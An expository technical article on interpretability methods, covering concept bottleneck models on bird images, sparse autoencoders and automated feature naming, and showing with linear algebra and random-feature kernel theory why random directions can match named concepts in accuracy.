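# Named features without explanatory content: random baselines for interpretability claims

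## Predictions made through named features

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning research that studies how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs. A network that classifies photographs or continues a text uses millions or billions of numerical weights, and nobody can read the reasons for an output directly from them. Researchers often try to describe the computation in words instead. They compute many quantities from the network's internal state, attach a phrase to each, such as "yellow underparts" or "legal terms", and explain a prediction by citing the phrases whose quantities contributed most. Such an explanation can look convincing even when the phrases add nothing to it. Some researchers therefore repeat the procedure with something random in place of the supposedly meaningful part and compare the results.

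A neural network processes its input in layers. The list of $n$ numbers that a layer produces for an input is the input's *representation* (or activation) at that layer, and it can be treated as a vector $x$ in $n$-dimensional space. A *feature* is a single number computed from a representation. Often it is the projection of $x$ onto one direction $d$, the sum $d_1x_1 + \dots + d_nx_n$, which grows as $x$ extends further along $d$. A *named feature* is one that a person or a language model has described. Researchers often use "feature" more loosely. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three working definitions of the word and advised against committing early to any of them.

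### One photograph of a bird

Much of the work on images uses CUB-200-2011, a collection of 11,788 photographs of birds from 200 species. The task is to identify the species. For each photograph, an annotator marked 312 visual attributes as present or absent. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) lists many of them, including dagger beak, striped breast, notched tail and yellow underparts.

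In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) studied classifiers that first score named concepts and then predict the class from those scores alone. A concept bottleneck model computes $f(g(\text{image}))$, where $g$ produces the concept scores and $f$ turns them into a class.

Suppose the image shows a small bird with a yellow belly. An image network turns the pixels into a representation. The last layer of $g$ has exactly one unit per attribute and converts the representation into 112 scores, with luck a high one for yellow underparts and a low one for dagger beak. Then comes the *readout*, the final model that turns feature values into a prediction. Here it is a single linear layer, so the total for species $k$ is

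$$s_k = b_k + \sum_{j=1}^{112} w_{kj}\,c_j ,$$

where $c_j$ is the score of attribute $j$, $w_{kj}$ is the weight of that attribute for that species, and $b_k$ is a constant. The model predicts the species with the highest total. To take invented numbers, a score of 0.9 for yellow underparts and a weight of 2 for some warbler add 1.8 to the warbler's total. A list of the largest such products can then serve as the explanation of the prediction.

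Koh and colleagues reduced the 312 attributes to 112 by cleaning the data. They considered the annotations noisy, so they took a majority vote within each species. For example, if more than half of the crows in the data have black wings, every crow counts as black-winged. They then discarded attributes that too few species had after the vote (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026, *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*).

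Training has to tie each unit to the attribute it is named after, because nothing in the architecture does. Koh and colleagues compared several ways of doing this. They trained $g$ and $f$ separately on the annotators' labels, trained $g$ first and then fitted $f$ to its outputs, and trained both at once on a weighted sum of species error and attribute error. The first two methods misclassified about 24 per cent of the test photographs and joint training misclassified 19.9 per cent, compared with 17.5 per cent for an ordinary network with no intermediate concepts. The average error on the attributes was about 3 per cent for all three methods.

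The model is less accurate, but users can correct it. A birdwatcher who notices a wrong score for the beak can overwrite it, and the readout recomputes the species. When Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections, accuracy rose substantially. Saralajew and colleagues describe inspection and correction as the method's two promised benefits. They object that the field judges progress by species accuracy and attribute accuracy, neither of which measures whether a score for "curved beak" depends on the beak.

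Annotation is expensive, so later systems get their attribute names from a language model. In *Learning Concise and Descriptive Attributes for Visual Recognition*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023) prompted GPT-3 for the visual features that distinguish each species. They scored these attributes with CLIP, a pair of networks that place images and texts in one shared vector space. An attribute's score is the cosine of the angle between the image's vector and the attribute's text vector, so each phrase has its own direction and the feature is a projection onto it, up to scale. A linear readout then predicts the species from the scores. Such pools can contain 10,000 attributes for the 200 bird species. The attributes are also very easy to replace, since any string of words has a text vector. Yan and colleagues report that 512 strings of random English words did as well as 512 attributes from GPT-3.

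### Features first, names afterwards

A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) reverses the order. It extracts a large set of features from the representations without being given a list of concepts, and the features are named afterwards.

Individual neurons often respond to several unrelated things, which makes them poor candidates for naming. Elhage and colleagues proposed the superposition hypothesis, which holds that networks represent more features than they have neurons by assigning features to directions that are almost at right angles. Because the angles are not exact, each active feature slightly interferes with reading the others. The benefit of representing more features outweighs this interference when features are sparse, meaning that few are active on any one input.

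Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, give a small example in which two features share a single number. Each feature is 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise, and the network stores only the difference $h = f_1 - f_2$. A positive $h$ indicates the first feature and a negative $h$ the second. This reading fails only when both features are present and cancel out, which happens with probability $p^2$, or once in 10,000 inputs if $p$ is 1%. A linear reading of $h$ does far worse, explaining at most half of the variance of either feature.

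A sparse autoencoder tries to recover such directions from a network whose features nobody knows in advance. It consists of an encoder and a decoder:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}} .$$

The encoder maps the representation $x$ to a much longer vector $z$, and the ReLU function sets every negative entry to zero. One entry of $z$ is a *latent*. The decoder rebuilds the representation as a sum of fixed directions, each multiplied by the value of its latent, and the full set of these directions is the *dictionary*. Training minimises

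$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j |z_j| .$$

The first term penalises reconstruction errors. The second penalises active latents, which drives most of them to zero, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. An autoencoder can reduce the second term without becoming any sparser by shrinking all its latents and lengthening all its directions to match. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) prevented this in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* by holding the directions at a fixed length. Some later designs drop the second term and limit the number of active latents directly.

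The usual measure of the reconstruction is *explained variance*, which Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, write as

$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \mathbb{E}[x] \rVert^2} .$$

Explained variance is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one no better than always guessing the average representation. Its calculation doesn't use the features' names or meanings.

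In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three autoencoders on the middle layer of Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet. The largest had about 34 million latents. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on a token (a word or piece of a word), and the reconstructions explained at least 65 per cent of the variance. One latent responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in both text and pictures, although the autoencoder's training data contained only text. In the largest autoencoder, about 65 per cent of the latents never became active in a sample of ten million tokens. Templeton and colleagues conceded that they had no rigorous method for checking whether the features capture what the model computes.

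### Writing the names and scoring them

Millions of latents are too many for people to name by hand, so language models do it. The current procedure goes back to OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, which applied it to all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 in 2023. A language model reads passages on which a feature is active and writes a short description. A language model then uses only that description to predict how active the feature is on other passages. The *automated interpretability score* measures how well the predictions match the real activity. In the original version, it is a correlation, with 1 for a perfect match and 0 for chance.

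Cunningham and colleagues listed results for the first five latents of one dictionary, in arbitrary order. GPT-4 described one as "legal terms and court case references", which scored 0.19. A description about the letter W scored 0.55. "Actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11, slightly worse than predicting without any description. The explaining model produced a fluent phrase for each latent, so only the score can show whether a phrase is informative.

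*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) made the procedure cheap enough for whole dictionaries, at an estimated 200 dollars to write a million descriptions. The explaining model receives 40 passages of 32 tokens each. In one example, the passages contain "return", "circle back" and "retreat", and the model describes the feature as words for directional movement or change. The paper also replaced the correlation with simpler tasks. In *detection*, the scoring model predicts whether a whole passage activates the feature. In *fuzzing*, it receives passages with certain tokens marked and predicts whether those tokens activate the feature.

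These scores are less reliable than their precision suggests. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) varied the text collection, the random draw of passages, the explaining model and the wording of the description. Together, these choices affected the scores more than the type of autoencoder did. For the correlation score on one small model, the draw of passages alone accounted for 59 per cent of the variance, and the autoencoder's architecture for less than 7 per cent. OpenAI also acknowledged that a high-scoring description may capture only a correlation between a feature and a kind of text, without explaining the mechanism behind the feature or its downstream effects. Better sampling would not remove this limit.

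Other methods examine the representation without relying on a written description. A *probe* is a small model trained to predict some property from a representation. Koh and colleagues fitted linear probes to their ordinary bird classifier, which had no concept layer, and the probes got 9.3 per cent of the attributes wrong. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not whether the network uses it. Researchers can test this with *ablation*, in which they remove a feature's contribution inside the model and record how the output changes. When Cunningham and colleagues removed a latent that was active on apostrophes, the main effect was to make "s" less likely as the next token, which is consistent with "s" following apostrophes in possessives and in words like "let's". Shi and colleagues rank evidence about features on a six-level scale, with probes near the bottom and interventions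 such as ablation near the top.

### Putting something random in its place

Testing explanations by randomisation owes much to earlier work on saliency maps, which mark the parts of an image most relevant to a classifier's decision. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, reasoned that a map which explains a trained network should change when the network's learned weights are replaced with random ones. They randomised the weights layer by layer, from the output downwards, and redrew the maps at each stage. Maps from plain gradients and GradCAM changed, but those from Guided Backpropagation stayed the same even when every weight was random.

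In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images, trained a network until it had memorised the wrong answers, and compared its maps with those of a properly trained one. Guided Backpropagation again marked plausible parts of the picture. They compared such methods to an edge detector, which outlines objects without using a network or training data. In a photograph of a junco, some methods still produced a recognisable outline of the bird after several blocks of the network had been randomised, although the signs of the values in the map no longer agreed with the original. People who judged by eye would have accepted the map. The check is still in use, and *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to a new kind of image classifier.

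A *random baseline* generalises this idea by running the same procedure with the supposedly meaningful part replaced by something random. In the bird example, that part may be the attribute phrases or the directions paired with them. For a sparse autoencoder, it may be the dictionary or the weights of the underlying language model. If the score holds up after the replacement, it was not evidence that the replaced part was meaningful. The original features may still be meaningful, but this score does not distinguish them from random ones.

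Names are especially vulnerable to this test because they play so little part in the computation. The formula for $s_k$ contains weights and scores but no words, so shuffling the 112 attribute names after training leaves every prediction unchanged, even if the unit for yellow underparts is now labelled "dagger beak". In the model of Koh and colleagues, the names affect the model only during training, through the annotators' labels used to train $g$. In that of Yan and colleagues, they act through the text vectors. In a sparse autoencoder, the names are added after training has fixed every number. If predictions are as good with the names shuffled or the features drawn at random, it is unclear what anyone learned from the names about how the network made its predictions.

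Random features do not always score as well as learned ones. Cunningham and colleagues compared their learned dictionary with random directions, among other baselines, and it scored clearly higher in the early layers of the language model but only slightly higher in the last. Later results are less favourable to the method. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied the weight-randomisation check previously used on saliency maps and often found similar scores with and without training. Korznikov and colleagues found that autoencoders with partly random components score close to fully trained ones.

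## Why enough random directions can replace named concepts in a linear model

When each concept score is a weighted sum of the entries of the representation, a linear readout on the scores is also a weighted sum of those entries. Many different sets of scores can produce the same readout, so random directions can replace named ones.

In work on concept bottlenecks, $z$ usually denotes the representation (rather than the latents of an autoencoder) and $d$ its number of entries. With $k$ concepts, the scores are $c = Wz$, where $W$ is a $k \times d$ matrix whose row $j$ is the direction for concept $j$. In the bird classifier of Yan and colleagues, the rows are the attributes' text vectors, up to scale.

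### Two scores called "furry" and "wooden"

Suppose $d = 2$, and a classifier computes the total for some class directly from the representation as $f(z) = 3z_1 - z_2$. Now force the prediction through two scores with arbitrary coefficients:

$$c_1 = z_1 + 2z_2, \qquad c_2 = 2z_1 + z_2 .$$

A readout with weights $a$ and $b$ computes $ac_1 + bc_2 = (a + 2b)z_1 + (2a + b)z_2$. This equals $f$ for every $z$ if $a + 2b = 3$ and $2a + b = -1$, which gives $a = -5/3$ and $b = 7/3$. For example, the representation $(2, 1)$ has scores 4 and 5, so the readout is $-20/3 + 35/3 = 5$, which matches $f = 3 \cdot 2 - 1 = 5$.

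If we name the first score "furry" and the second "wooden", the explanation of this prediction is that "wooden" contributed +11.7 and "furry" −6.7. If we swap the names, the explanation is that "furry" contributed +11.7. The total is still 5, and the totals for all other inputs stay the same.

Other coefficients would change the explanation too. With $c_1 = z_1 + z_2$ and $c_2 = z_1 - z_2$, the weights become 1 and 2, and the contributions for the same input are 3 and 2. The first score, named "furry", now counts in favour of a class that it counted against before, although the model's predictions are identical.

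If we add a third score, $c_3 = z_1 + z_2$, to the original pair, the contributions are no longer unique. Since $c_1 + c_2 = 3c_3$, raising the weights of $c_1$ and $c_2$ by any amount $t$ and lowering the weight of $c_3$ by $3t$ leaves every total unchanged. At $t = 5/3$, the weight of "furry" is zero. Training settles on one of these solutions, often because of a penalty on large weights, so a ranking of concepts by contribution partly reflects the penalty.

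### Any $d$ independent directions will do

The construction fails only if the two scores are multiples of each other. For example, if $c_2$ were $2z_1 + 4z_2 = 2c_1$, the readout could produce only multiples of $z_1 + 2z_2$.

Random coefficients almost never cause this problem. If we draw the rows of $W$ one at a time from a continuous distribution such as the Gaussian, any first few rows, as long as there are fewer than $d$, span a subspace with fewer than $d$ dimensions. The next row has probability zero of landing in that subspace, just as a random point in a plane has probability zero of landing on a given line. After $d$ draws the rows therefore span the whole space. $W$ then has full column rank, so its pseudoinverse $W^{+}$ satisfies $W^{+}Wz = z$ for every $z$.

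Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, use the pseudoinverse to write down the readout. For a classifier $f(z) = w^{\top}z + b$, take the weights $\tilde{w} = (W^{+})^{\top}w$ and keep the constant $b$. Then

$$\tilde{w}^{\top}c + b = w^{\top}W^{+}Wz + b = w^{\top}z + b = f(z).$$

Doing this for each class in turn reproduces all the totals, and with them the predicted class and any probabilities computed from the totals.

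Once $k$ is at least $d$, a linear readout on random scores can compute the same functions as a linear classifier on the representation, so its accuracy measures the representation. The same is true of scores with correct names, since 512 independent, perfectly named directions in a 512-dimensional representation also give this set of functions.

The argument needs only independent rows, not Gaussian ones, so it also applies to phrases, whose text vectors will normally be independent. In *Concept Flow Models*, Wang and Paschke (2026) made phrases from one to five random dictionary words. With 1,000 of these phrases and a 512-dimensional version of CLIP, they came within about 0.2 percentage points of the accuracy of a linear classifier on the representation itself, measured on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet photos.

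### Fewer scores than dimensions

When $k$ is smaller than $d$, the readout can reproduce only those weight vectors $w$ that lie in the $k$-dimensional subspace spanned by the rows of $W$. Srivastava and colleagues bound the resulting loss in their Theorem 4.1. They assume that the entries of $W$ are independent standard normal numbers and that the representation varies at least a little in every direction. Let $\lambda_{\max}$ be its variance along the direction in which it varies most. The expected squared error of the best linear readout is then

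$$E(k) \le \lambda_{\max}\left(1 - \frac{k}{d}\right)\lVert w \rVert^2 \quad \text{for } k < d, \qquad E(k) = 0 \quad \text{for } k \ge d .$$

The expectation runs over inputs and over draws of $W$, with the best readout for each draw.

The factor $1 - k/d$ comes from symmetry. We can split $w$ into a part inside the subspace and a remainder $r$ orthogonal to it. The readout can copy the part inside, and its constant can absorb any average difference, so the remaining error is the variance of $r^{\top}z$, which is at most $\lambda_{\max}\lVert r \rVert^2$. Gaussian draws are equally likely to point in any direction, so the expected squared length of $r$ is the same if we fix the subspace as the span of the first $k$ coordinate axes and rotate $w$ at random instead. The squares of the $d$ coordinates of $w$ add up to $\lVert w \rVert^2$, and by symmetry each has expected value $\lVert w \rVert^2/d$.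 On average, the first $k$ coordinates therefore hold a share $k/d$ of the squared length, which leaves $1 - k/d$ for $r$. For example, 128 random directions in 512 dimensions capture a quarter of the squared length on average.

Srivastava and colleagues offer the theorem as the explanation of what Yan and colleagues saw with random English words. However, the theorem is a pessimistic guide to how many random scores a classifier needs, because it uses $\lambda_{\max}$ as the variance in every direction. Suppose that $d = 2$, the two entries of the representation are uncorrelated with variances of 100 and 1, and $f(z) = z_2$. The bound for a single random score is $100 \cdot \tfrac{1}{2} = 50$, but a readout that ignores the score and always outputs the average of $f$ has an error of only 1.

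The theorem also concerns the totals, but accuracy depends only on which total is largest. In Wang and Paschke's experiments, 64 random phrases were enough for about 90 per cent accuracy on the ten classes of CIFAR-10, though the representation has eight times as many dimensions. The linear classifier on the full representation reached just under 95 per cent.

### Distances after a random projection

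Researchers often explain the success of random concepts with the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma. Suppose $d$-dimensional representations are projected onto a random $k$-dimensional subspace, and all lengths are then multiplied by $\sqrt{d/k}$ to make up for the average shrinkage. According to the lemma, if $k$ is large enough, the distance between every pair of points stays nearly the same.

Lahiri, Gao and Ganguli (2016), in *Random projections of random manifolds*, derive the lemma in two steps. For one vector and a small $\varepsilon$, the probability that its length changes by more than the fraction $\varepsilon$ is at most $2e^{-k\varepsilon^2/4}$. A cloud of $P$ points has $P(P-1)/2$ distances, and the probability that at least one of them changes by more than $\varepsilon$ is at most the sum of the separate probabilities. To push this sum below a tolerated failure probability $\delta$,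 it is enough that

$$k \ge \frac{8\ln P + 4\ln(2/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2} .$$

The dimension $d$ does not appear in the formula, and the number of points enters only through its logarithm.

The linear readout $w^{\top}z$ can be written using only lengths, as a quarter of $\lVert w+z \rVert^2 - \lVert w-z \rVert^2$, so a projection that nearly preserves these lengths also nearly preserves the readout. This suggests a simple readout from the random scores that requires no matrix inversion and weights each score in proportion to the dot product of its direction with $w$. With Gaussian rows, the weights $\tilde{w} = Ww/k$ give $w^{\top}z$ on average, with a typical error that shrinks like $1/\sqrt{k}$.

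At the sizes common in this field, though, the formula requires many random directions. For the 11,788 photographs in the bird collection, it gives about 9,600 for a distortion of at most 10 per cent and a failure probability of 1 per cent, whereas 512 are enough to recover a 512-dimensional representation exactly. The formula is only a sufficient condition, so fewer directions may be enough, but for representations of this size the full-rank argument, rather than the lemma, explains why random concepts work. The lemma is more useful when representations are very wide.

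The lemma also covers only the points counted in $P$, but a classifier has to handle new photographs. Baraniuk and Wakin (2006), in *Random Projections of Smooth Manifolds*, extended it to a whole manifold, a smooth and possibly curved surface on which all the inputs lie. One of their examples is the set of images that a camera records of one scene as its position changes. Each image has many pixels, but the surface has only as many dimensions as there are ways to move the camera. They prove the result by applying the lemma to a finite set of points on the surface and its tangent planes, then showing that the points in between behave similarly. The sufficient number of projections no longer depends on the number of data points. It grows in proportion to the dimension $m$ of the manifold, but only with the logarithm of $d$, of the surface's volume, and of a condition number that is large when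 the surface bends sharply or nearly touches itself.

Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, apply this result to concept scores. Evidence suggests that the representations of trained networks lie close to manifolds with $m$ far below $d$, though they caution that this may not hold everywhere. Where it does hold, many fewer than $d$ random scores could preserve the geometry of the representations. It is also hard to calculate from the theorem how many scores a real network would need. Lahiri and colleagues point out that the bounds of Baraniuk and Wakin contain constants of around 3,000 and rely on properties of the manifold that are difficult to compute. Their own approximate bounds, for manifolds drawn from a Gaussian model, are more than a hundred times tighter.

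### Representations that fill few dimensions

If the surface is flat, these constants drop out, and Schmalwasser and colleagues can construct the readout explicitly. Suppose all representations lie in an $m$-dimensional subspace, so that $z = Us$, where the $m$ columns of $U$ are unit vectors at right angles to each other and $s$ holds the $m$ coordinates. The concept scores are $c = \sigma(Wz)$, where $W$ has $k \ge m$ random Gaussian rows and $\sigma$ is an invertible function, such as tanh, applied to each score.

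First undo $\sigma$, which gives $\sigma^{-1}(c) = WUs$. The matrix $WU$ has $k$ rows and only $m$ columns, and it has full column rank almost surely. Its pseudoinverse therefore recovers $s$, and multiplying by $U$ recovers the representation:

$$z = U(WU)^{+}\sigma^{-1}(c).$$

Applying the original classifier to this $z$ leaves every prediction unchanged. If the scores are projections with no $\sigma$ applied, all the steps are linear and combine into one linear readout. If $\sigma$ is tanh, the readout must first invert it, which a linear layer cannot do exactly.

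In the two-dimensional example, suppose that $z_2 = 2z_1$ for every input. Then $c_1 = z_1 + 2z_2 = 5z_1$, and the target $3z_1 - z_2$ equals $z_1$. The "furry" score $c_1$, with a weight of 1/5, therefore reproduces the classifier by itself.

The same saving can be very large in high dimensions. If the representations fill 20 of 512 dimensions, 20 random scores are enough to recover them exactly, although with 20 scores the bound in Theorem 4.1 has fallen by only 4 per cent. Preserving distances takes far more projections. For a flat subspace of 20 dimensions, with 10 per cent distortion and a 1 per cent chance of failure, a formula from Lahiri and colleagues gives about 162,000. A fitted readout can correct for the distortion, so the projection doesn't have to preserve distances.

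Curvature takes away part of this advantage. Suppose the inputs lie on the curve $z_2 = z_1^2$, which is still one-dimensional. The score $c_1 = z_1 + 2z_1^2$ is zero both at $z_1 = 0$, where the target is 0, and at $z_1 = -\tfrac{1}{2}$, where the target is −1.75, so no readout can get both right from this score alone. If $z_1$ is always positive, $c_1$ does determine the target, but the relation is not a straight line, so a small neural network could learn it but a linear readout could not. Schmalwasser and colleagues therefore assume a nonlinear readout for curved manifolds. For a linear readout, the relevant dimension is that of the flat space containing the whole surface, which can be as large as $d$.

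No real representation is perfectly flat, so recovery is approximate in practice. Schmalwasser and colleagues tested recovery by training a linear decoder to rebuild the representations from random scores. On four image collections, the decoder's error fell as they added scores.

### What the readout must be free to do

The weights −5/3 and 7/3 are right for one pair of directions and almost no other, so someone has to fit the readout after the directions are in place. If an ornithologist instead decided beforehand how much yellow underparts should count towards each species, replacing the direction for yellow underparts with a random one would ruin the predictions.

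Schmalwasser and colleagues made a similar comparison using synthetic images of objects of known shape, colour and texture. They learned the concept directions from images that looked very different. A fitted readout classified every test image correctly, while a readout fixed to the true rule from concepts to classes got 21 per cent right. The directions were poor rather than random, but fitting the readout hid this in the same way.

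The algebra shows that suitable weights exist, but training still has to find them from a limited number of examples. A penalty on large weights also acts on $\tilde{w}$ rather than on $w$. A model fitted to the representation and one fitted to the random scores can therefore differ somewhat even when $k$ exceeds $d$.

Limiting the readout to a few scores is a more serious obstacle for random directions. If each class may use five scores, an exact match requires $w$ to lie in the span of five random directions, which has probability zero when the representation fills more than five dimensions. In 512 dimensions, five directions fixed in advance capture about 1 per cent of the squared length of $w$ on average. Choosing the five best-aligned directions from a pool of 512 raises this to roughly 8 per cent. A direction learned for yellow underparts may lie much closer to the $w$ for a warbler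 class. Srivastava and colleagues therefore propose comparing models at the same small number of effective concepts, and find that random layers lose accuracy quickly as this number shrinks.

The restriction is weaker when representations fill only $m$ of the $d$ dimensions, because five fixed random scores then keep a share of $5/m$ rather than $5/d$, or a quarter if $m = 20$. This may partly explain why a random layer with an average of five scores per species still reached 68.9 per cent accuracy on a network already trained to recognise the bird species. Because the restriction applies to each class separately, the 200 totals compared in a decision among 200 species can together draw on every score in the layer.

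Wang and Paschke restrict the readout's structure by replacing it with a tree of smaller decisions, each with its own concepts. Each branching point needs on the order of $d$ random concepts to keep the classes separable, so a tree with four branching points needs about four times as many as a single readout.

The argument also depends on scores with many digits. For example, the directions $c_1 = z_1 + 2z_2$ and $c_2 = z_1 + 2.01z_2$ are nearly parallel but still independent, and the weights 703 and −700 reproduce $3z_1 - z_2$ exactly. But rounding both scores to one decimal place can throw the total off by as much as 70.

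Binarising the scores, which replaces each one with 1 if it is positive and 0 otherwise, is an extreme case of rounding. In the original example, the representations $(2, 1)$ and $(1, 4)$ have the scores $(4, 5)$ and $(9, 6)$. Both become $(1, 1)$, so no readout, linear or nonlinear, can separate them, even though the target is 5 for one and −1 for the other. The recovery proof excludes this case by requiring an invertible $\sigma$.

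Adding more binary scores restores some of the information. Two random directions divide the plane into four wedges, and three divide it into six. In 512 dimensions, 112 directions make $2^{112}$ regions. But $z$ and $2z$ always fall into the same region, so no number of scores can recover $z$ exactly. Binarised random scores are nonlinear features of the representation, so the rank of $W$ no longer determines what a readout can compute from them.

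## Random nonlinear features and kernel approximation

If each random projection passes through a nonlinear function such as a cosine, a linear readout of the results can compute functions that no linear readout of the representation itself could. Kernel theory describes what such a readout computes when there are many random features, and the result depends very little on which features were drawn.

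### Predicting by similarity

A *kernel* is a function $k(x, y)$ that measures how similar two inputs are, whether the inputs are raw data or a network's representations. (From here on, $k$ no longer counts concepts.) The most common choice is the Gaussian kernel,

$$k(x, y) = e^{-\lVert x - y \rVert^2/2},$$

which is 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 as they move apart. Not every measure of similarity qualifies. A kernel must be positive definite, which means that $k(x, y)$ equals the dot product of two feature vectors computed from $x$ and $y$, although these vectors may be infinitely long.

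To predict, a kernel method compares the new input with each of the $n$ training inputs and adds up the similarities, each multiplied by a fitted coefficient:

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_i\, k(x_i, x).$$

Suppose the training inputs are 0 and 3, with coefficients 1 and −1. A new input of 1 has a similarity of 0.61 to the first and 0.14 to the second, so the prediction is 0.61 − 0.14 = 0.47.

*Kernel ridge regression* computes the coefficients from the training labels $y$ as $\alpha = (K + \lambda I)^{-1}y$, where $K$ is the $n \times n$ table of similarities between training inputs and $\lambda$ is a penalty that keeps the fit stable. The table is the bottleneck because, according to *High-Dimensional Learning in Finance* (Fallahgoul, 2025), the method needs memory proportional to $n^2$ and computing time proportional to $n^3$. With half a million training examples, the table has 250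 billion entries.

### Random cosines

Rahimi and Recht's *Random Features for Large-Scale Kernel Machines* (2007) avoids the table of pairwise kernel values by computing a moderate number of random features whose dot products approximate the kernel, then fitting an ordinary linear model to them.

Their construction rests on Bochner's theorem. It concerns continuous kernels that depend only on the difference $x - y$, scaled so that $k(x, x) = 1$. Every such kernel is the average of a cosine over some probability distribution $p$:

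$$k(x, y) = \mathbb{E}_{w \sim p}\left[\cos\left(w^{\top}(x - y)\right)\right].$$

For the Gaussian kernel, $p$ is the standard normal distribution. Now draw $D$ directions $w_j$ from $p$ and $D$ offsets $b_j$ uniformly between 0 and $2\pi$, and define the features

$$\varphi_j(x) = \sqrt{\tfrac{2}{D}}\,\cos(w_j^{\top}x + b_j).$$

Each feature is a wave across the input space with a random orientation, spacing and starting point, chosen without looking at any data.

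To see why the dot product of two such feature vectors approximates the kernel, take one feature and multiply its values for $x$ and $y$. By the identity $2\cos A\cos B = \cos(A - B) + \cos(A + B)$,

$$\varphi_j(x)\,\varphi_j(y) = \frac{1}{D}\left[\cos\left(w_j^{\top}(x - y)\right) + \cos\left(w_j^{\top}(x + y) + 2b_j\right)\right].$$

The offset cancels in the first cosine, and the average of that cosine over $w_j$ is the kernel by Bochner's theorem. In the second cosine, $2b_j$ is spread evenly around the circle, so the positive and negative values average to zero. The sum over $j$ is therefore the mean of $D$ independent terms, each with expected value $k(x, y)$.

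Rahimi and Recht tried the method on five standard datasets. On one with 32,000 examples, a linear model on random Fourier features misclassified 14.9 per cent after nine seconds of computing, while an exact support vector machine, another kernel method, misclassified 15.1 per cent after seven minutes. But on a forest dataset with 522,000 examples, the random Fourier features had an error of 11.6 per cent and the exact method 2.2 per cent. A different kind of random feature divides the input space with randomly placed grids and records which cell of each grid an input falls into. With 50 grids, it matched the exact method's error of 2.2 per cent. The two kinds of feature approximate different kernels, and the second kept more of the local detail that this task required.

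### How many features are enough

Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the mean of independent bounded terms can stray from its expected value. If each of $D$ terms lies in an interval of length $\ell$, the probability of an error of at least $\varepsilon$ is at most $2e^{-2D\varepsilon^2/\ell^2}$. The bracket in the product formula is a sum of two cosines, so it lies between −2 and 2. With $\ell = 4$,

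$$\Pr\left(\left|\sum_j \varphi_j(x)\varphi_j(y) - k(x, y)\right| \ge \varepsilon\right) \le 2e^{-D\varepsilon^2/8}.$$

For 5,000 features and an error of 0.1, the exponent is −6.25 and the bound is about 0.4 per cent.

This is pessimistic. Sutherland and Schneider (2015), in *On the Error of Random Fourier Features*, derived the exact variance of the approximation, which is at most $1/D$ for the Gaussian kernel. With 5,000 features, the standard deviation is at most 0.014, so an error of 0.1 would be about seven standard deviations. They also found that using each direction twice, once in a cosine and once in a sine, without offsets, gives a lower variance. For this variant, Hoeffding's inequality gives a failure probability below 1 in 100,000 with the same 5,000 features.

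A predictor needs the similarities for many pairs at once. 1,000 inputs form 499,500 pairs, and adding up their failure probabilities shows that about 14,700 features with offsets are enough to keep every error below 0.1 with 99 per cent probability. As in the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, the required number of features grows only with the logarithm of the number of inputs. Halving the tolerated error requires four times as many features.

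### Random kitchen sinks

The method also works with features other than cosines and distributions other than the Gaussian. Rahimi and Recht (2008), in *Weighted Sums of Random Kitchen Sinks*, considered any bounded feature $\varphi(x; w)$ with parameters $w$. Their procedure draws $D$ sets of parameters from a distribution $p$ chosen in advance, keeps them fixed, and fits only the weights of the sum. They then asked how much less accurate this is than choosing the features carefully.

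The comparison is with functions that combine all possible features,

$$f(x) = \int \alpha(w)\,\varphi(x; w)\,dw, \qquad |\alpha(w)| \le C\,p(w).$$

The condition on the right means that $f$ may not rely heavily on features that $p$ rarely produces. With $n$ training examples, the expected loss of the fitted sum on new inputs exceeds that of the best such function by an amount that shrinks in proportion to

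$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{D}}.$$

The first term is the error from limited data, and the second is the error from drawing features at random instead of choosing them. Once $D$ is well above $n$, most of the bound comes from limited data.

To see where the second term comes from, suppose each drawn feature has the weight $\alpha(w_j)/(D\,p(w_j))$. Dividing by $p$ corrects for some features being drawn more often than others, so the expected value of the sum is exactly $f$. The condition on $\alpha$ keeps each term from exceeding $C/D$, and averaging shrinks the random error in proportion to $C/\sqrt{D}$. With 10,000 features, the sum's typical distance from $f$ is at most $0.04\,C$ in 99 per cent of draws. Good weights therefore exist for almost any draw, and fitting only has to find weights that do about as well.

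In the experiments, the features were decision stumps, which test whether one entry of the input exceeds a threshold. The random version picked the entry and the threshold at random. The comparison method, AdaBoost, searches for a useful stump at each step and reached good accuracy with only a few. The random version needed more stumps to match that accuracy but was between ten and a thousand times faster for a given error rate.

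A small problem may need only a few random features. In the Carnegie Mellon University lecture *Random Feature Machines, a.k.a. Random Kitchen Sinks* (2021), a logistic regression on 30 random cosines correctly classifies every point in two classes of 100, though these are the same points it was fitted to.

### A second draw

Suppose two people each draw 5,000 random cosines and fit a readout to the same training data. The two sets share no features, because the directions come from a continuous distribution. But both sets approximate the same kernel, so both readouts approximate the same kernel predictor.

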